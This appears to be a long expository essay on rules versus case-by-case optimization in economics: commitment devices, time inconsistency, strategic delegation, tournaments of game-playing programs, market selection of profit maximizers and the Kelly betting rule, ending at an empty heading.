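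The success of simple rules doesn't show that human intuition works well. Behavioral Scientist describes a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with experts in medicine and psychiatry. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the other 65 were ties. In such comparisons, many of the winning algorithms were very simple, and some just counted the signs for and against a diagnosis. They had the advantage of giving the same answer every time, whereas nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers twice contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. Most comparisons between algorithms and people have taken place in stable environments, so they don't show whether experts would do better after a sudden change.

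## When does binding oneself to a rule beat choosing the best act each time?

An agent known to pick the best act at every moment can earn less than one that has given up some of its choices, because suppliers, rivals and partners react to what they expect it to choose. More data and computing power can't solve this problem, which can arise even when the agent's model is perfect. It didn't affect Walmart's forecasts because shoppers didn't react to them.

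Suppose the shopkeeper's usual supplier closes, and only one tailor can replace it. He will make 20 coats to her design for $40 each, and she will pay when he delivers. The order would earn her $867 on average. But no other shop would want these coats, so once he has made them, her best act is to offer him $5 each, and his best act is to accept. If he foresees this, he won't start work, and she will have nothing to sell. If she were norm-bound and he knew it, he would make the coats.

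In Heiner's model, an extra option hurts agents that use it at the wrong time. The shopkeeper would use hers at the right time, but it still hurts her because the tailor knows she has it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who gains by giving up options. A house is worth $20,000 to him and only $15,000 to anyone else. The seller could hold out for $19,000, knowing that the buyer would rather pay it than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, his best act is to accept $16,000.

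The seller could have made a similar bet first. If each side binds itself before hearing about the other's bet, the house may stay unsold. A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time to respond and believes it will hold.

### Why governments break good plans

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem in economic policy. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain, but would build dams to protect any houses that were there. People who know this build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the dams. If they had been sure the government would never build dams, they would have stayed away. Patents raise the same issue. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every company copy it, but a government known to do that would get fewer inventions.

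Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. With a natural rate of 5%, a simple version is

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose the central bank wants to minimize inflation² + unemployment². If people expect no inflation, its best choice is 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment from 5% to 2.5% and the total loss from 25 to 12.5. But people who understand the bank won't expect zero. If they expect 2.5%, its best choice is 3.75%. Its best choice matches their expectation only when both are 5%. Unemployment is then also 5%, and the loss is 50. If the bank were bound to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be 25.

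A central bank's best plan is to promise zero inflation and keep the promise, but once people have set wages and prices accordingly, the bank does better by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even when all households are identical, so it doesn't depend on conflicts between citizens.

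Milton Friedman argued for policy rules on the grounds that governments don't know when their actions will take effect or how strongly. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a government that knows both. They also simulated a government that kept recalculating its best investment tax credit as companies adapted to the previous one. In one run, the first two revisions helped, but the policy it eventually reached was clearly worse than never changing the credit. In another, each revision made the economy fluctuate more.

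Kydland and Prescott (1977) recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and suggested that changes to a rule take effect only after two years. The delay makes promises believable but slows the response to events the rule wasn't designed for, such as a slump in which Taylor's rule prescribes an interest rate too far below zero to set. A government should therefore bind itself where it is easily tempted to break its promises and unexpected events do little harm.

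### Two firms in one market

The value of a commitment is easy to calculate in the market used in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output.

If B produces q, A's profit from producing x is x × (1 − x − q), which is highest at

x = (1 − q)/2

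When both firms follow this formula, each produces 1/3. The price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

Now suppose A can commit to an output before B chooses. B still follows the formula, so A's profit from committing to x is x × (1 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. B then produces 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and A earns 1/8 while B earns 1/16.

Once B has chosen to produce 1/4, A's best act is to cut its output from 1/2 to 3/8, which would earn it 9/64 instead of 8/64. But if B knew that A was free to cut back, B would not have chosen 1/4, and the two firms would be back at 1/3 each. A earns more than it would in that case only because it can't cut back after B has chosen.

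John Vickers (1985) and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that a firm's owner can create this kind of commitment by hiring a manager and paying her for something other than profit alone. If her pay depends on profit plus a bonus of b for each unit sold, she chooses the output (1 + b − q)/2, which is higher than a profit maximizer's. If only A's owner offers a bonus, the best bonus is 1/4, which leads to the same outputs as the commitment to 1/2.

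But B's owner can offer a bonus too. An owner whose rival offers a bonus of b should offer (1 − b)/4, so both offer 1/5. Each manager then produces 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each firm earns 2/25.

| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only A commits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
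| Both pay a sales bonus | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Both commit to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both hold back | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

So commitment raises a firm's profit if only one firm does it, but if both do, both earn less and only their customers gain. Neither owner would drop the bonus alone, because her profit would fall from 0.080 to 0.063. This can change if managers help set their own bonuses. Fanti and colleagues found that once managers have more than a third of the bargaining power, they push the bonus so high that an owner no longer gains by being the only one to offer it.

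The last row of the table concerns modest aims instead of commitment. If each firm produces 1/4, both earn 1/8, but either could gain another 1/64 by raising its output to 3/8. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, point out that firms willing to ignore such a small gain can sustain the monopoly price without any agreement. Two satisficers with an aspiration level of 1/8 would therefore earn more than two maximizers. But a satisficer that kept producing 1/4 against a maximizer would earn only 3/32, or 0.094, less than it would earn if both firms maximized.

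### When rivals do not give way

Commitment doesn't always hurt when everyone does it. In the duopoly, A gains by making B produce less. If firms compete by setting prices instead, each wants the other to charge more, so a firm gains by committing to a high price. Armstrong and Huck describe a market in which each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two profit maximizers with no costs each charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one commits to 0.714, the other's best response is 0.679. Both then earn more, with 0.446 going to the firm that committed and 0.460 to its rival.

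Sklivas (1987) found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, the outcome moves toward perfect competition if firms compete in quantities and toward collusion if they compete in prices. But Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that if owners have enough control over the incentives, the outcome is the same whether managers set prices or quantities.

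All these results assume that a rival responds to a commitment by maximizing its own profit. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested this with 72 students who played owners and managers in a market like the one above. In theory, every owner should have offered the sales bonus, but owners did so in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. When only one manager had a bonus, the other should in theory have cut production from 20 units to 16, but on average produced much more. Because rivals didn't cut production as far as predicted, the owners were right to avoid the bonus.

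Armstrong and Huck compare these managers to players in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many people turn down offers of less than a quarter of the money, though accepting would leave them richer. A person known to refuse unfair offers gets better ones, so the managers' stubbornness also worked as a commitment.

A later experiment supported the theory better. In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) let owners decide how much weight their managers should give to the other owner's earnings. Where theory favored aggressive managers, owners chose aggressive incentives 74% of the time. But where theory favored cooperative managers, as in price competition, owners chose aggressive incentives about 60% of the time. Potters and Yang also describe Matthew Bloomfield's study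 of real pay contracts. In industries where companies compete in quantities, pay based on revenue was more common when there were fewer rivals, but only after a new rule made companies disclose executive pay. This fits the theory, since a secret contract can't influence a competitor.

### Conscience as a commitment

A sales bonus makes a firm more aggressive, but an agent can also commit itself to being trustworthy. The philosopher David Gauthier explored this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximizer" always does what benefits her most. His "constrained maximizer" is both a maximizer and norm-bound. She wants just as much for herself, but she cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating.

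Gauthier tested the two dispositions in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player therefore earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now put one cheat among constrained maximizers, who earn 3 with one another. If they recognize her with probability r, they cheat her back and she earns 1. Otherwise she earns 5. Her average is

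5 × (1 − r) + 1 × r = 5 − 4r

This is less than 3 only if r is more than 1/2, so a cheat gains unless others recognize her more than half the time.

Constrained maximizers must recognize cheats even more reliably if they sometimes mistake one another for cheats. If each does so 20% of the time, they average 2.76 with one another instead of 3, and they have to recognize a cheat 56% of the time. The share of cheats in the population also matters, because a constrained maximizer earns nothing from those she fails to recognize. With a recognition rate of 60% and no false alarms, constrained maximizers earn more than cheats only while cheats make up less than half the population.

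The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can recognize an honest disposition by the emotions that come with it. A person with a conscience feels guilty about cheating even when nobody could catch her, so she passes up some profitable opportunities. But feelings like guilt show in the face and voice, and someone who is honest only when it benefits him would lack them and find them hard to fake. Other people can therefore pick the person with a conscience as a partner for ventures that depend on trust. Frank expected some cheats to remain, because when nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

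His argument changes how much the shopkeeper loses by refusing to sell mislabeled coats. When no customer could recognize a dishonest shop, she lost $383 a winter. If 31% of customers could recognize one and bought nothing there, a dishonest shopkeeper's average earnings would fall from $1,250 a winter to about $863. The honest shopkeeper earns $867, so refusing would cost her nothing.

### Axelrod's tournament and the extortioners

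People who deal with each other repeatedly can watch what the other person does, so they don't need to read faces. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other. The winner, tit for tat, was one of the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. In a second tournament, 62 entrants who knew the earlier results tried to beat it, and it won again.

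Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it never cheats first. It won because it got most opponents to cooperate and so earned a good average payoff, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. But never outscoring an opponent is a weakness if survival depends on relative profit.

A maximizer that knew it was playing tit for tat would cooperate until the last of the 200 rounds and then cheat, winning by 602 to 597. Armstrong and Huck cite research showing that simple imitators like tit for tat do almost as well as the smartest opponents in many kinds of games. Two maximizers that each knew the other was a maximizer would do far worse. Both would cheat in the last round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first, and they would score only 200 each.

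Later work showed that tit for tat isn't always the best rule. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by mistake, they retaliate against each other for many rounds and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. More forgiving rules avoid this. A rule's success also depends on which other programs enter. At an anniversary tournament in 2004, a University of Southampton team entered many programs that could identify one another by their opening moves. Most of them then gave up points to help a few teammates, which took the top places.

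In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found rules that can exploit a maximizer. A player can choose her probabilities of cooperating so that, over a long match, her average score above 1 is a fixed multiple of her opponent's, whatever the opponent does. For a multiple of three, one such rule is to cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if only the opponent cheated
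- 7/26 if only she cheated
- 0 if both cheated

An opponent who adapts to maximize his own score will end up cooperating every time, since that is the best he can do. He averages 1.91 points a round while the rule-follower averages 3.73, which Press and Dyson called extortion.

A maximizer gives in to extortion because doing so raises its own payoff. Tit for tat does not give in, and both it and the extortioner end up with a payoff of 1. Two extortioners also get 1 each, so extortion, like the sales bonus, works best when few others use it. In experiments by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, people often refused to cooperate fully with extortionate programs, even though this lowered their own earnings. Generous programs earned more than extortionate ones.

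### The waiting rule in the Santa Fe auction

In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a tournament for programs that trade in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and anyone can accept the best offer on the other side. The $10,000 prize was divided in proportion to trading profits. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared 30 programs and found that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed those that predicted prices statistically, optimized explicitly or used sophisticated learning methods.

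The economist Todd Kaplan wrote the winning program. It mostly waited while others haggled, then took the deal when the best bid and the best asking price were close or time was running out. Suppose the highest bid for a coat is $68 and the lowest asking price is $70. A waiting buyer who values the coat at $100 can take it for $70 without having revealed anything about what she would pay.

The rule is to wait for others' offers, so it relies on other traders to find the right price. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that when different kinds of programs traded together, prices typically converged to the level where supply equals demand, and the traders captured nearly all the possible gains. The rule did best when the other traders used a mix of strategies. But when every trader waits, nobody makes the offers they are all waiting for, so trades come late or not at all and the rule does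 badly.

Imitation lowers profits in both the auction and the duopoly, but for different reasons. A firm with a sales bonus profits because its rival knows about the bonus and produces less. Kaplan's program would have earned just as much if nobody had known how it worked, so its success is evidence about heuristics, not commitment.

Simple trading rules have kept winning in some later tests. Cliff analyzed more than 3.4 million simulated trading sessions in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. When supply and demand changed over time, simpler strategies routinely beat Adaptive-Aggressive, a program researchers had considered the best of its kind.

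### Would a maximizer simply adopt the rule?

A maximizer has good reason to follow a rule if doing so yields more than choosing each act separately. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this idea rule-rationality in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008). A rule-rational person follows the rule that does best on average across many similar situations, even where another act would yield more, whereas an act-rational person picks the best act in each situation. Someone who turns down $20 of a $100 prize in an ultimatum game loses $20, but if she usually bargains with people she will meet again, a habit of refusing bad offers may earn her more over her lifetime.

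Aumann's explanation works even if nobody else knows the rule. In *Rule rationality* (2016), Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter model people who treat several different games as if they were one, and whose opponents can observe this habit. The habit then works as a commitment. For example, if suppliers know that a shopkeeper always pays the agreed price without asking whether she could get away with less, she will find it easier to place unusual orders.

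The objection is right about aims. The duopoly's owners were maximizers who hired managers with other goals because doing so raised their profits. Gauthier's constrained maximizer also wants as much as she can get. So the success of commitment counts against choosing each act separately, but not against aiming to get as much as possible.

But deciding to follow a rule isn't enough. Suppose the shopkeeper is an act-by-act optimizer who sees that she would do better as a person who keeps her word. She can promise the tailor $40 a coat and mean it. When the coats arrive, though, offering $5 will still be her best act, and the tailor knows that she always takes her best act. She needs something that stops her from reconsidering, such as an enforceable contract, a bet like the one in Schelling's example, or a conscience, and the tailor has to believe that it will stop her. Critics of Gauthier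 similarly argue that it may be rational to become a constrained maximizer but not to act like one when the moment comes.

Repeated business can take the place of a binding rule. If the tailor would make her 20 coats every winter but never deal with her again after being cheated, breaking her word saves her $700 once and costs her an average of $867 every later winter. If the chance that both will still be in business the next year is the same every year and above about 45%, paying the full price is her best act even if she has no scruples.

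The difference appears when the shopkeeper announces that this winter will be her last. If she has kept her word only because it benefited her, she now has no reason to, and the tailor will refuse the order. If she is norm-bound and he knows it, he will make the coats. But he can't tell which she is from her record of paying on time, because both kinds of shopkeeper would have paid in full every winter until now.

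## Does competition between firms select for profit maximizers?

A firm can stay in business while earning less than it could. Economists who accept the market selection hypothesis argue that competition will eventually remove such a firm, because firms that earn more will expand at its expense. If they are right, the surviving firms will act like maximizers whether their managers calculate, imitate or guess.

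### From Alchian to Nelson and Winter

The argument began with a weaker claim by Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, that a firm needs only positive profits to survive and gets them by doing better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. He also pointed out that a manager facing uncertainty cannot follow the instruction "maximize profits", because one act may have a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread, and she can't know in advance which will earn more.

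He also imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict where people will still be driving. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labor will have lower costs and gain market share, even if no manager changes the size of her workforce. So an economist can correctly predict what an industry will do even if he is wrong about how its managers think.

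Luck makes it hard to learn much from the firms that survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss per second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years. So we can't infer much about a company's skill from its having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many similar companies started out.

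Other economists soon strengthened the claim. In 1951 Stephen Enke argued that in competitive industries only firms that come close to maximizing will survive. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that businesses prosper and expand when their behavior is consistent with maximizing returns, and otherwise lose resources. He concluded that economists could assume firms act as if they were maximizing, just as they could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the physics. But as Alchian's loafing runners show, competition can only select from behavior that some firm has already tried, so it can't favor maximizers if no firm maximizes.

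Sidney Winter examined the argument more formally in 1964 and 1971, and again with Richard Nelson in 1982. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that firms in this work pay for their growth out of retained profits, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. The conclusion depends on four conditions:

- Firms behave differently from one another, and at least one behaves as a maximizer would.
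- Each firm keeps its way of behaving. If every shop chose a new markup at random each year, last year's winners would be bigger but no more likely to choose well this year.
- Firms turn their profits into growth instead of paying them out.
- The most profitable way of behaving stays the most profitable as the mix of firms changes. Nelson and Winter ensured this by fixing prices and giving all firms the same technology.

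Even when all four conditions hold, selection can be slow. Suppose two chains of the same size reinvest all their profits, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%. The faster chain will have 90% of their combined business after 120 years, and 99% after 250. Few markets stay the same for that long. Armstrong and Huck cite evidence that a set of improved farming methods spread through England and France at about one mile a year. They also describe a business that sold bagels and donuts to offices at prices apparently too low to maximize profit, although a trained economist ran it.

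### Prices that respond to the survivors

Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who relies on selection to justify an assumption should model the selection itself. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley modeled it with prices that depend on what the firms produce. Each firm has a single owner, who decides how much of its revenue to reinvest and spends the rest on herself. They showed that if two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of the industry's capital shrinks to zero. A maximizer will therefore drive out a less profitable firm that uses the same technology.

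The owners' patience matters because a firm's growth depends on its return multiplied by the share its owner reinvests. Suppose a profit-maximizing firm turns every $100 into $110, and its impatient owner reinvests 90% of the $110. The firm will start the next period with $99. A less profitable firm that turns $100 into $108, and whose owner reinvests 95%, will start with $102.60. If this continues, the less profitable firm will come to dominate the market.

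The firms must also compete directly. If each of two firms is the only producer of an essential good, neither can eliminate the other, however badly one is run. As a firm's output shrinks, the price of its product rises sharply and restores its profits.

The results so far support the first half of the hypothesis. The second half is that an industry of surviving maximizers will behave as standard theory predicts, but Blume and Easley found that it may not. In one of their examples, two firms use the same input, say clay, to make two goods that people want together, say cups and saucers. The first firm makes 1 cup and 0.1 saucers from a unit of clay, while the second makes almost no cups and 1 saucer.

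If the first firm has too much of the industry's capital, it makes too many cups. The price of cups falls, the firm loses money, and it can afford less clay next time. Then there are too few cups, their price jumps, and the firm makes a large profit and expands too far again. These swings die out if people are fairly flexible about the ratio of cups to saucers they buy, but continue forever if a 10% change in the relative price of cups changes that ratio by less than about 4%.

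In a case where it changes by about 2.5%, the cup maker's right share of capital is 53%. If the cup maker starts with 60%, its share in the next four periods is 40%, 81%, 33% and 91%. Both firms get the most revenue they can from the clay they can afford, yet the industry never produces the right mix.

Adding firms can make the outcome worse. In another example, a third firm makes 0.9 cups and 0.15 saucers from a unit of clay, and a fourth makes 0.3 cups and 0.7 saucers. Both are inefficient because the first two firms could together make more of both goods from the same clay. Dividing a unit 30:70 between the first two would beat the fourth firm, and another division would beat the third. But in simulations where people insisted strongly enough on having cups and saucers together, only the two inefficient firms survived.

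These firms survived because they made a more even mix of goods, so changes in relative prices affected them less. Large swings slow a firm's growth even if its average return is high. A firm that grows by 50% in one period and shrinks by 40% in the next loses 10% overall, while one that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 5% gains 4.5%.

Maximizers with better technology can lose this way even to firms that aren't trying to maximize. If the two efficient firms merged and divided their clay sensibly, they would drive out the others. But an entrepreneur who discovered the cup maker's technology and entered a market of inefficient firms could lose everything, even if she started with a third of the industry's capital.

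Investors with perfect foresight would end the swings by moving money out of the cup maker before each loss, but they would also never fund a non-maximizing firm. If investors make mistakes, bad firms can survive for as long as their funders still have money.

### Why maximizing dividends leads to bankruptcy

In the cup-and-saucer market, a firm's returns depend only on prices, not luck. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms whose earnings vary randomly and that go bankrupt if they run out of money. Contrary to Friedman's conclusion, they found that a profit maximizer is certain to fail eventually, while many other firms have a chance of surviving forever.

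Profit here means the expected total of the money a firm pays out, with later payments discounted at the interest rate. A firm that maximized its earnings instead would never pay out anything, so its investors would get nothing. A profit maximizer therefore has to decide how much money to keep in reserve. Each extra dollar in reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but the benefit shrinks as the reserve grows, and past a certain point the owners would rather have the dollar now.

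The best policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches a fixed ceiling, and then pay out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses can always use it up. Such a run may be very unlikely in any given decade, but it will happen eventually.

Suppose a chain of coat shops earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and the interest rate is 10%. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a ceiling of about $574,000. A maximizing chain that starts with this much in reserve will last about 28 years on average.

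A chain could instead follow the rule of paying out the same amount every year. Its chance of never going bankrupt is then

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

where m is its average annual earnings, w is the annual payout, y is the starting reserve, and s is the variance of annual earnings. If it starts with $574,000 and pays out $80,000 a year, it has a 44% chance of lasting forever. If it gets through the dangerous early years, its reserve will usually keep growing until a run of losses long enough to exhaust it is extremely unlikely.

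The owners earn less in exchange for this safety. At 10% interest, the expected payments from the maximizing chain are worth $1 million today, and those from the rule-following chain about $639,000. But investors who put in $574,000 would still come out ahead, and they might not have a better use for their money. Dutta and Radner show that a firm has this slack if it is more productive than the least productive firm that can still get funding. If everyone could copy the best firms instantly, investors would fund only maximizers. The threat of a takeover could also stop a firm from hoarding too much cash.

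New firms don't change the result. Suppose ten chains of each kind open every year, each with $574,000. The number of maximizers will level off at about 280, since they last 28 years on average. About 4.4 of each year's ten rule-following chains will last forever, so after 1,000 years there will be about 4,400 of these permanent survivors.

The maximizers may take even longer than that to fail. If the chain's earnings varied half as much, a maximizer would last about 137 years on average, and new technology or a change in fashion might well ruin it first. Counting firms can also be misleading. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model in which firms that aim to survive become the great majority, while the few remaining maximizers end up with most of the wealth.

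The optimizer who ordered 20 coats every winter closed because she ignored the risk of closing. Dutta and Radner's maximizer takes that risk fully into account and still accepts it, because its owners value money paid out now more than money in the distant future. Their result therefore counts only against maximizing dividends. A firm that maximized its chance of survival would also be a maximizer, and it would usually outlast one that maximized dividends.

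### Hurting rivals and copying winners

When an industry has only a few firms, each can affect the others' profits. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may outlast its competitors by giving up some of its own profit, if doing so reduces theirs by more. He called this behavior spiteful.

In the duopoly described earlier, two maximizers each earn 4/36. If one raised its output from 1/3 to 1/2 and the other did not react, the first firm's profit would fall to 3/36 and its rival's to 2/36. This spiteful firm is in more danger than before, but if hard times eliminate the weaker firm, it will survive. Spite doesn't work for one shop among thousands, because its extra output hardly changes the price.

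Schaffer's result counts most clearly against firms that maximize current profit. A far-sighted maximizer might also give up profit for a few years if it expected to have the market to itself afterward.

Firms can produce a similar result without intending harm, by copying one another. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied a small group of firms that tend to copy whichever of them has been most successful and occasionally try something new. In the long run, they all produce the output that would maximize their profit if they took the price as given. This drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, as in a perfectly competitive market.

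To see why, suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 1/3 and one experiments with 0.4. They sell at the same price, so the larger producer earns more, 0.107 against 0.089. The other firm copies it, and each then earns 0.080, down from 0.111 at the start. Experiments with higher output keep looking successful until the price falls to zero, the cost of production in this example. An experiment with lower output looks like a failure, even though each firm would earn more if both adopted it.

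*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other situations, including the use of shared resources. For example, the fishing crew with the largest catch may earn the most even as the fishing ground declines, so other crews will copy it.

But *The evolution of walrasian behavior* relies on the firms being identical. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) proves that the prediction fails with even the slightest difference in fixed costs. A firm with lower rent can earn the highest profit even when it chooses its output badly, so others may copy that output, and any level of output can spread. In experiments, people still tended toward the competitive outcome.

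Satisficers can end up at the opposite extreme. In 2000 the economist Huw Dixon modeled an economy with many markets, each with two firms. A firm keeps its output level as long as it earns at least the economy-wide average profit, and otherwise it tries a different level. Investors might impose this standard by replacing managers whose results are below average.

In the duopoly, two firms that both happen to limit their output to 1/4 earn 1/8 each. The average profit in the economy can never exceed 1/8, so they have no reason to change. Pairs that compete harder eventually fall below the average and have to experiment. Each pair that finds the profitable combination raises the average, which puts more pressure on the rest. In the long run, all the firms behave as if they had formed cartels, without making any agreement.

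Vega-Redondo's imitators and Dixon's satisficers follow equally simple rules, but they compare themselves with different firms. An imitator copies a more profitable firm in its own market, even if that firm got ahead by lowering everyone's profit. A satisficer compares its profit with the average across markets, where the most profitable pairs of firms are those that restrict output. A satisficer paired with a maximizer can't settle at low output, because the maximizer's extra output will push the satisficer's profit below the average and make it experiment again.

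### Maximizing by accident

The most favorable case for Friedman's claim is a model in which firms make no decisions. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, Luo (2009) modeled an industry that one new firm enters each period, whether or not there are profits to be made. Each firm's output is set at random when it enters and never changes, and the firm leaves only when its total losses exceed its total profits. Luo proved that if firms are tiny compared with the market, entry costs are low and enough time passes, the survivors will almost certainly be those that happen to produce close to the profit-maximizing output.

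Constant entry causes this. An earlier model of Luo's, from 1995, covered firms that all sell the same product, such as bakeries selling identical bread. Suppose a bakery's average cost per loaf is lowest, at $2, when it bakes 10,000 loaves a week, and in general is

$2 + $(q − 10)²/100

where q is its output in thousands of loaves. When bread sells for $2.25, any bakery that makes between 5,000 and 15,000 loaves can cover its costs. New bakeries keep opening, and those that survive add to the supply and push down the price. At $2.04, only bakeries that make between 8,000 and 12,000 loaves can cover their costs, and at $2.01 the range is 9,000 to 11,000. An economist who assumed that bakers maximize their profits would predict their output almost perfectly, though none of them has calculated anything.

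In the 2009 model, firms sell different products and have different costs, and producing the right amount is no longer enough to survive. A firm must also have the most efficient technology and the most favorable demand.

Luo reaches the opposite conclusion from Dutta and Radner largely because they treat luck differently. Luck affects Luo's firms only when they enter the market. After that, their costs and demand do not fluctuate, so a firm with the right output never suffers a random run of losses. Luo's firms also keep all their profits instead of paying out whatever exceeds a ceiling. Each firm is tiny and its output never changes, so none can hurt its rivals much or cause the kind of swings that ruined the efficient cup maker.

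Luo's surviving firms neither want to maximize profit nor are able to calculate how. So when competition does select for "as if" maximizing, it rewards profitable behavior, whatever produces it. Such competition also leaves very little room for costly scruples. A bakery whose norms added two cents to the cost of every loaf could not survive at a price of $2.01. In Dutta and Radner's model, however, a highly productive firm could afford such a cost and still attract investors.

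The table shows how maximizers do under different conditions.

| Conditions | Result for maximizers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are fixed, technology is the same, and firms reinvest their profits | Win | They grow fastest |
| Many tiny firms enter, and earnings do not fluctuate randomly afterward | Win, along with any firm that behaves like them by chance | Entry pushes the price down until other firms lose money |
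| Investors recognize the best firms, and anyone can copy those firms at once | Win immediately | Nobody funds the others |
| Each firm is the only producer of something essential | Tie | A shrinking firm can charge more |
| The maximizers' owners are less patient | Can lose | They reinvest too little |
| Relative prices swing widely | Can lose to less efficient firms | Large losses cancel out large gains |
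| Earnings are random, and firms can go bankrupt | Lose eventually if they maximize dividends | They pay out reserves they will one day need |
| There are few firms, and survival depends on relative profit | Can lose to spiteful firms | Spite costs rivals more than it costs the spiteful firm |
| Two firms share a market, and satisficers aim for the economy's average profit | Two maximizers earn less than two satisficers, but one maximizer beats one satisficer | Holding back pays only if both firms do it |

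## Do markets reward investors who maximize expected wealth?

Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. She doubles her stake if she wins and loses it otherwise. Each dollar she stakes on heads becomes $1.20 on average, so she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. After 20 rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2^20, or about 38, times her starting money. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of winning all 20 rounds is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. The average is high only because she would have about a million times her starting money if she won every round.

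### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose the investor always stakes the same fraction of her wealth, f. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of the time, so her long-run growth rate per round is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth. At the best stake, raising f slightly adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

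0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f)

The solution is f = 0.2. If the chance of winning is p, the same steps give f = 2p − 1. Staking 20% makes her wealth grow by about 2% a round.

The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 rounds. The typical result is the median, which comes from 180 wins and 120 losses.

| Stake in each round | Average final wealth | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,500 | $2,300 |
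| 20% (Kelly) | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | $266 billion | $12 |
| 100% | $14 trillion trillion | $0 |

Few people find this rule on their own. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on such a coin. Winnings were capped at $250. A player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money would reach the cap about 95% of the time, but only 21% of participants did, and 28% went bust. The average stake was a sensible 15%, but participants kept switching between very small and very large bets, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip.

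*Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) points out that staking everything can be reasonable for a player who has money outside the game. If there were only one flip, a player with $25 in the game and another $100 at home would stake all $25 if she applied the Kelly rule to her whole $125. Maximizing expected wealth and maximizing its expected logarithm lead to very different choices only when the bets are large compared with everything the investor owns.

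### Investors who bet against each other

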